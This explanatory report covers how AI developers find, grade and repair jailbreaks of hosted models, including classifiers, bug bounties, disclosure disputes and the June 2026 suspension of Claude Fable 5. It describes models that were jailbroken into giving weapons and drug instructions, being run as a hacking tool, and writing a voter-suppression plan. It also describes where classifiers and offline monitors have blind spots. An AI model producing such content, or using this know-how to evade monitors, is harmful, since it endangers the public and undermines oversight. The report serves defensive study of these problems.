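# How frontier AI developers update their safeguards after a jailbreak

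## What are the safeguards on a hosted AI model, and why do they need constant updating?

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's computers or a cloud partner's, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT both work this way. Because users don't have a copy of the model, every request and answer passes through a server, where the developer can inspect it and intervene.

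Developers use that position to apply safeguards, which are measures meant to stop their most capable models from helping with serious harm, chiefly the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that the safeguards should have blocked. Most public detail on how the safeguards work comes from the developers' own documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most.

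### Refusal training and classifiers

One layer of protection is trained into the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to shape its behaviour. This includes refusal training, in which the developer shows the model examples of requests to decline or rewards it for declining them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, this method changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. The model can still produce a harmful answer, and rewording a refused request sometimes elicits one.

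The other main layer is the safeguard classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores how likely a request or answer is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request that led to it.

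Classifiers have to check every exchange, so Anthropic runs them in two stages to limit the computation. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little computation, screens all exchanges and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only detects whether the content concerns a sensitive topic such as biology.

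A classifier blocks a request when the score it assigns passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests (false positives), and raising it does the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues first set most of their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how much protection the classifiers gave at those thresholds.

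Anthropic also blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on a range of requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that are lightly disguised. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and blocked almost all biology requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model".

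Fallback makes such a wide margin easier to tolerate. Instead of refusing a blocked request, the system sends it to a less capable model, which can answer with less risk.

### One harmless and one harmful request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. Asking the model to fix a known flaw in a piece of code is benign, while asking it to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is prohibited. The two categories in between are low-risk and high-risk "dual use", for requests that are useful to both defenders and attackers.

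The programmer's request reaches the classifiers first. They check the message and everything else the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The score stays below the threshold, so Fable writes the fix, and the programmer sees no sign that a classifier was involved.

A programmer's request to repair a flaw can look much like a request to hunt for one, so its score may fall inside the safety margin. When it does, the app runs the same request on an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, shows a notice about the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Businesses that connect through the programming interface have to turn on this fallback themselves. Until they do, they receive a response with a refusal marker and, usually, the policy area that triggered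 the refusal.

The ransomware request should score far above the threshold, and the classifier blocks it before Fable produces any text. It too goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own safety systems and may block it again. A few kinds of request, including attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning, do not go to a second model.

If the classifier misses the ransomware request, Fable's refusal training is the next barrier, and the model may write a reply declining to help. To the user this can look much like a classifier's block, but the model writes a refusal as an ordinary answer, while a block comes from a separate system that can also cut an answer off halfway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that only a classifier's block triggers the fallback. The distinction matters for repairs because a developer can replace a classifier without changing the model.

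Besides these two safeguards, developers use offline monitoring, in which slower and stronger classifiers check conversations after they have happened. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), offline monitors perform better because they don't face the time and cost limits of live use, but they cannot intervene as harm occurs. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from certain classifiers when their legitimate work requires it.

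### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. By Anthropic's account, a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Some writers use "universal" more broadly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of a passage of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any forbidden request, whatever the subject.

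The two kinds differ greatly in difficulty. Anthropic once ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early set of classifiers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question. Four of them did so on all eight, and each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

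Anthropic's weapons safeguards focus on universal jailbreaks because the company expects a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that yields only one answer would be of little use. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help would be enough. That expectation also fits cyberattacks less well. Under Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, can be serious enough to require a response even when the technique is narrow.

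### Why developers expect their defences to fail

A reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5. On June 30, 2026, as Anthropic prepared to bring the model back, it wrote that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. Five months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues also stated, when writing about the company's best classifiers, that no defence is perfectly robust.

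Developers train a classifier on a large set of examples because nobody can write down every harmful request in every possible wording. The classifier then generalises from those examples to text it has never seen. According to CNAS, the resulting boundary between harmful and harmless is an approximation that better data can sharpen, but some part of it always remains exploitable. Attackers look for its errors, which ordinary users seldom encounter, so a classifier's accuracy on everyday traffic is a poor guide to how well it will withstand attacks.

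Attackers can also keep trying, and they need to succeed only once. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts in tests still get past safeguards about half the time. Anthropic's strongest classifiers do much better. In Cunningham and colleagues' final round of red-teaming, in which people attacked the system on Anthropic's behalf, about 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability. That rate is very low, but an attacker with automated tools can make very many attempts.

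So far, safeguards have held up well until someone attacked them in a new way. In more than 3,000 hours of early red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's first classifiers that drew out answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. Later testing of the same basic design found 13 serious vulnerabilities, four of which let testers get answers to every target question, partly because the output classifier judged answers without seeing the requests behind them. Anthropic developed the exchange classifier in response, and testers attacked the system built on it for about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

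That was in January 2026. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a new attack method in February that needs only a model's visible responses. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. When it tested Fable 5, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. These findings suggest that a good test result does not stay valid for long, though they do not show that any one defence got worse, because the models and their safeguards differ.

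A safety margin wide enough to stop nearly every attack would also block legitimate requests, so developers face strong pressure to narrow it. Two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% by rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it. Anthropic later announced that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives than before, in part because it had decided to let the model search for software flaws. A good share of safeguard updates therefore loosen the defence. Developers also generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model, because the probe reads the internal activity of one particular model.

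### Why the developer can repair a hosted model

A defence that sometimes fails is much easier to accept if the developer can fix it. The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguard on its servers, and the new version then applies to later requests, whether or not users know about it. The update can take longer to reach everyone when several companies serve the same model. Anthropic's new biology classifier reached its own apps and platform on August 6, 2026, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

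Developers cannot force safeguard updates onto copies of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such a release one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot see how people use them. It can publish a corrected version, but the people running the model choose whether to install it, and someone who wants the harmful output will keep the old copy.

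Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, by running it without a classifier or by training it not to refuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and this works on any model with enough data and training. Companies that build on open weights can add classifiers, but each company then has to maintain its own defence.

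### The update loop and the three kinds of repair

In May 2025, Anthropic described its approach for hosted models as making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that occur and improving the defences in response. This work breaks down into a loop of six steps.

1. Find. Someone discovers that a technique gets past the safeguards. It may be a paid outside tester, a partner company, the developer's own monitoring or a firm that watches public forums.
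2. Judge. The developer works out what the jailbreak unlocks, who could use it and how urgent a fix is.
3. Build. Engineers prepare a repair.
4. Test. They check that the repair stops the technique and its close variants, and measure how many more harmless requests it blocks.
5. Release. The developer puts the repair into live use.
6. Watch. It looks for new bypasses and for complaints about false positives, either of which starts the loop again.

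The repair in the third step can take three forms. The simplest and quickest is to change the classifier's threshold, which requires no training. However, the new threshold applies to every request, including those unrelated to the jailbreak. And if the classifier gives the attack a very low score, any threshold low enough to catch it would flag more harmless requests than users would tolerate.

Retraining the classifier is more selective. The developer adds examples of the new attack, and the classifier learns to recognise that pattern while the model stays the same. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days. If an attack exposes a design flaw, the developer may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocks the technique reported against Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, but it also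 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The most fundamental fix is to retrain the model to refuse the new attack. This strengthens the model's own refusals, which are the remaining safeguard when a classifier misses an attack. Retraining is normally the slowest option, because new weights can change how the model responds to any request, so the developer has to test far more than the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum warns of over-refusal, where a model patched this way many times starts to refuse legitimate requests, such as medical questions. It regards training against known attacks as a baseline defence that may still fail against new kinds of attack.

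## How do developers learn that a safeguard has been bypassed?

A developer has a record of the requests its classifier blocks, but a successful jailbreak doesn't appear there because the classifier scored the exchange as harmless and let it through. To find out about the jailbreak, the developer needs either a report from someone who knows the technique or a second, more careful look at past conversations.

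Before release, the developer's staff, government institutes and private firms look for ways to bypass a new model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, such testers spent thousands of hours in total on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. After release, many more people try to break the safeguards, and few of them work for the developer.

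### Bounties for biological weapons jailbreaks

A bug bounty offers to pay outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other firms, hosts Anthropic's programmes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 from the public challenge on chemical weapons. In spring 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a short invitation-only round, and on May 22 it moved the participants to an ongoing programme that tests the classifiers in live use (Anthropic, 2025).

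The ongoing programme started with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000, paying more for jailbreaks that work on more questions and produce better answers. Anthropic justified the top figure by calculating that if a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, $26,000 comes to $520 an hour. The four people who answered every question in the public challenge also took 50 hours on average. But the expected wage is far lower, because few people in that challenge succeeded, and a tester who spends 50 hours without finding a universal jailbreak may earn little or nothing.

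By May 2026 the top reward had risen to $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The programme accepts applications all year and focuses on biological threats. Anthropic gives each accepted tester a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers ordinary users face. The tester looks for a technique that gets detailed answers across the set and submits it through HackerOne. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and has sole discretion over the payment.

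OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, set a stricter test. A tester had to find one prompt that worked from a new chat and got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The contest covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the first person to succeed would receive $25,000. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later frontier models and doubled the reward to $50,000. A win still requires a universal jailbreak that defeats a "predefined biosafety challenge", though the announcement doesn't repeat the April rules.

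These terms affect which jailbreaks each company is likely to hear about. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, so testers have a reason to submit partly successful techniques. Under OpenAI's April rules, a technique that answered four of the five questions, or that needed a long conversation to work, could earn at most a smaller, discretionary award. OpenAI's offer is therefore best suited to finding the most dangerous kind of jailbreak. The change to an ongoing programme means that someone who finds a jailbreak between contests no longer has to wait for the next one to submit it.

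### Channels for other jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks don't involve biological weapons, and both companies offer less for them. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for misuse of its products more broadly. It covers attacks in which someone's text hijacks another person's AI agent (a system that acts for a user, for example in a web browser), if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports and pass them to each other as needed.

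Jailbreaks are out of scope there. For example, OpenAI won't reward researchers for getting a model to use rude language or return information anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. For jailbreaks in particular fields, it refers researchers to its private contests.

Anthropic also handles jailbreaks separately from security flaws. Its security bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a jailbreak to email a separate address with enough detail to reproduce it. For security flaws, the company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith. Because the policy excludes jailbreaks, someone who reports one can't count on either promise.

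When Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme specifically for reporting jailbreaks that could be used in cyberattacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes its terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. They may also report it to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the programme covers only Fable 5.

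Anthropic announced on June 30 that it was also creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. Constant monitoring matters most for jailbreaks that attackers are already using, because a report that arrives on a Friday evening could otherwise sit unread until Monday.

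Some jailbreaks fall outside all of these programmes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, reported on a test by the news site Transformer less than two weeks before the US midterm elections. After a long conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an 11-page plan for a social media operation to discourage Americans from voting, with 135 fake TikTok personas and 3,000 further accounts to flood comment sections. Neither Anthropic's biology bounty nor its cyber programme covers such a finding, so a researcher who made it could report it only through the email address.

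### Looking for jailbreaks that nobody reports

People who jailbreak a model to commit crimes have no reason to tell its developer, so the developer has to find this kind of use itself. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial tool for breaking into computer systems on top of jailbroken Claude models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

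Anthropic learns of bypasses mainly by monitoring stored conversations offline. It uses the results to estimate how often people get past the live classifiers, to measure how often those classifiers block harmless requests, and in some cases to identify a new jailbreak and improve the classifiers. Anthropic does not specify in its 2025 reports how many flagged conversations a person reads, or how soon.

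A monitor can only check conversations that the developer has kept, and Anthropic acknowledges that retention and privacy rules limit its monitoring. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data. The company wrote that the change has real downsides with customers but lets it research and mitigate jailbreaks. After a report, investigators can search the retained data to see who else has used the same technique. If the monitors miss an attack and nobody reports it within the 30 days, investigators may have no data left to examine.

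It is hard to know how many jailbreaks the monitors miss, because nobody has a full list of the successful ones in ordinary traffic. Bounty traffic partly solves this problem, since testers submit the jailbreaks that worked. Anthropic therefore planned to run its monitors on the bounty participants' conversations. If testers reported 20 successful jailbreaks and the monitors flagged 15, Anthropic would know that the monitors had missed a quarter of them. The programme's current terms still list this test among its aims, but Anthropic's 2025 reports give no result. The result would probably overstate how much the monitors catch in ordinary traffic, because bounty testers work from a fixed set of questions on blatantly dangerous topics, while a careful attacker can spread requests over many accounts and phrase each one to look innocent.

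Once a monitor has flagged a user, the developer can restrict or close the account. OpenAI evidently does this, since its Safety Bug Bounty covers ways of evading suspensions and bans. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from certain classifiers but reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on if it sees signs of misuse. Closing an account doesn't stop other people from using the same jailbreak, so the developer still has to repair the safeguard.

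Developers also look beyond their own servers. Anthropic pays threat-intelligence firms, which track criminal activity online, to watch public forums and black markets. These firms look for universal jailbreaks that people have posted or put up for sale, and for leaked API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model. Some customers are exempt from the classifiers that block harmful requests, so a key stolen from one of them is as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

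Anthropic can also compare its bounty with black-market prices. If universal jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty, people who find them have a reason to sell them instead of reporting them, and the company has said it might then raise its rewards. Under its 2025 plan, news that seriously weakened its case for the safeguards would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, who would have 30 days to investigate and act.

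Anthropic has argued that attackers are unlikely to keep a powerful biological jailbreak secret for long. An attacker working alone would have to find one well before all the bounty testers, independent researchers and people who post jailbreaks for fun. An attacker who buys one would need a seller who deals only with buyers willing to keep quiet, and any of those buyers could claim the bounty instead.

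This argument works best if universal jailbreaks are rare, because everyone searching then tends to find the same few. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. An attacker targeting models like those two could easily use a jailbreak that no tester has tried. Anthropic's own red-teaming suggests that universal jailbreaks are much rarer in models protected by its classifiers, at least for the biological and chemical questions it has tested most. The argument doesn't carry over to hacking, as Trim's tool illustrates, because a criminal can make money from a jailbreak by using it quietly.

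### Public claims and the Amazon report

Some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them through official channels. The developer then learns of the technique at the same time as everyone else, and first has to check whether the claim is true. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a case from June 2026 in which an "AI hacker" with a public following claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

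Anthropic learned indirectly that Fable 5's cyber safeguards had been bypassed. Amazon researchers had found the bypass, and the US government became aware of their report. On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received the order that led it to suspend the model. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote that day that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. Anthropic later promised to share information quickly with officials, but that promise mostly covers what the company tells the government. The June case showed that officials also need to share evidence with developers, who can't repair a bypass until they know what it is.

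### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave published the fullest criticism of these arrangements in August 2026. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, which gives them first-hand knowledge and also a stake in how companies treat outside testers.

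Their main complaint is secrecy. Everyone who joins Anthropic's biology bounty signs a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without Anthropic's consent they may not reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. OpenAI's April contest put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a similar agreement.

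The case for some secrecy is strong, and the two critics accept it. If a researcher publishes a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, anyone can use it to obtain dangerous information. But the critics object that the agreements have no end date. In software security, researchers have traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company repaired it, then published it. Meanwhile, they could still warn other affected companies in private.

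Jailbreaks may justify a longer silence than software flaws, which Anthropic has noted are generally easier to find and patch. A software patch often removes the faulty code, whereas a retrained classifier may still miss a variant of a jailbreak it has learned to block, and a published prompt could help attackers find that variant. This is a reason to withhold the prompts and the harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should be unable to say, a year after the repair, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division, in which confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.

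They also object that developers grade the jailbreaks themselves, usually against rubrics that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has an incentive to rate a finding as minor. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. The two want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

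The agreements may also put off some of the testers the companies want. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 contest, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News criticised the terms, and one who works in the field wrote that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable testers stay away. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer this by publishing how many people they invite and how many decline.

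Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can run a channel without these restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company opened it because of government pressure over Fable 5, and they want the same terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks. The terms may also differ because instructions for a weapon can't be recalled once they are released, whereas defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model has exposed.

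### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, and accept only reports of conventional security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts.

Google doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's own estimates for repairs range from days to months, which partly supports both sides. But Google's reason is about how long repairs take, and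 a company that needs months for a repair has more reason to learn of the problem early.

The two critics also tried Google's tools. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are designed for reporting a single bad response and have no place to describe the method that produced it, which is what engineers need when a jailbreak is universal.

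### Reports that went unanswered

SpaceXAI directs people who find problems with its models to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper says he used that address in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak. He says he attached screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Someone at xAI may have read the message and acted on it, but a researcher who hears nothing further can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored the email, and so has little reason to write again.

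Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a developer documents its models' risks, injured people could later use that record to show negligence. By the same logic, a company that acknowledges a jailbreak report can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it led any company to ignore a particular report.

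A security researcher's complaint against Anthropic surfaced in December 2026. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an automated news item on a Greek technology site, relays his claim that the company failed to answer his messages about a jailbreak it had earlier marked "resolved". He had found seven jailbreaks that worked on various language models and reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic. A few days before the company's stock market listing, he retried one called "Inception" and found that the same prompts still worked.

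The item's links and details point to David Kuszmar, who described his findings in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in July. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) called for slower deployment and more research into the safety of language models. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, had already publicly warned in April 2025 that the jailbreak, Inception, affected several companies' services. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the warning, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), credited Kuszmar with reporting it.

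That record confirms that the jailbreak existed and that Kuszmar reported it, but only his word supports the claims that the prompts still work and that Anthropic ignored him. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly by December 5, when the Greek item came out. "Resolved" might mean that the company had blocked the technique on its model at the time, or only that it had closed the report. The subject matter may also have played a part, because the seven jailbreaks drew out instructions for firebombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment, while Anthropic's weapons classifiers at first covered only biology. If no classifier covered the topic, the fix would have depended on the model's own refusals, which are slower to change.

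### Sharing jailbreaks between companies

Inception, like many other jailbreaks, worked on several companies' models. A report to one developer is therefore useful to the others if it reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

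Bounty agreements can restrict researchers from telling other developers about a jailbreak. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks people to report separately to every affected company. Participants in its biology bounty, however, need Anthropic's consent before reporting a jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic can share the finding, because participants agree that it may store, share or publish whatever they submit. Whether a rival learns of a shared weakness therefore depends on the company that received the report, which may have safety reasons to tell the rival but competitive reasons not to.

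Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose giving this task to an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. They would also jointly fund the rewards. The clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model and how long the fixes took.

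Their model is CERT/CC, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Kuszmar's case suggests that reporting a flaw this way doesn't guarantee a fix. CERT/CC published his finding and named the affected companies, yet by his account the jailbreak still worked on Claude more than a year later. FLARE-AI also depends on developers choosing to respond.

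## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is, and what happens when they disagree?

When a developer receives a jailbreak report, it has to decide how serious the jailbreak is. Repairs take engineers' time and often increase the number of harmless requests a classifier blocks, so the developer can't treat every finding as an emergency. It usually decides alone and in private. In June 2026, however, the US government disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

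### The four factors in Anthropic's 2025 plan

In May 2025, Anthropic said four factors would determine how it responds to a jailbreak and how quickly. The first is whether the technique is publicly known. The second is how effective it is, meaning how many harmful requests it works on and how much of its ability the model keeps. The other two are the resources each possible repair would need and the effect on legitimate users.

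The quality of the answers matters because many jailbreaks make them worse. In its public challenge on chemical weapons, Anthropic graded answers by counting details that an unguarded model usually includes. On one of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks averaged 5.1 points and the unguarded model 8.6. On another, the jailbreaks scored slightly higher (4.8 against 4.4). Anthropic thinks much of the overall gap exists because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a patient attacker might have obtained more detail.

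The factors can conflict. If a universal jailbreak is circulating on a public forum, Anthropic has reason to release a crude fix immediately, even if it blocks many biology students' questions. If only one bounty tester knows of a technique and it produces poor answers, the company can wait for a more precise fix. Anthropic published no weights or cut-offs for the factors, so an outsider who knew all the facts about a jailbreak couldn't predict the response.

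### How Fable 5 came to be suspended

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with safeguards meant to prevent the public from using the model's exceptional hacking ability.

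A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release of Fable 5 several times and that officials had not objected. A person close to Anthropic went further, saying in the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model. Axios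 reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. The models stayed up, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed an export-control letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision to block access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

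Lutnick's letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic itself decided to cut off American users as well, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

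Lutnick did not have to show that the jailbreak was severe. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he relied on. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that foreign military intelligence services, such as China's or Russia's, might obtain. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

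The decision also needed few people's approval. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he answered that assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body. The government has not published any assessment of the jailbreak made before June 12, so it is hard to tell how carefully anyone checked the technical claim.

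### Two accounts of the same finding

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted model, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

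Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that Friday night. It wrote that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only demanded that it take Fable down. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach that day.

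Anthropic later tested its claim about other models, and by June 30 it had found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

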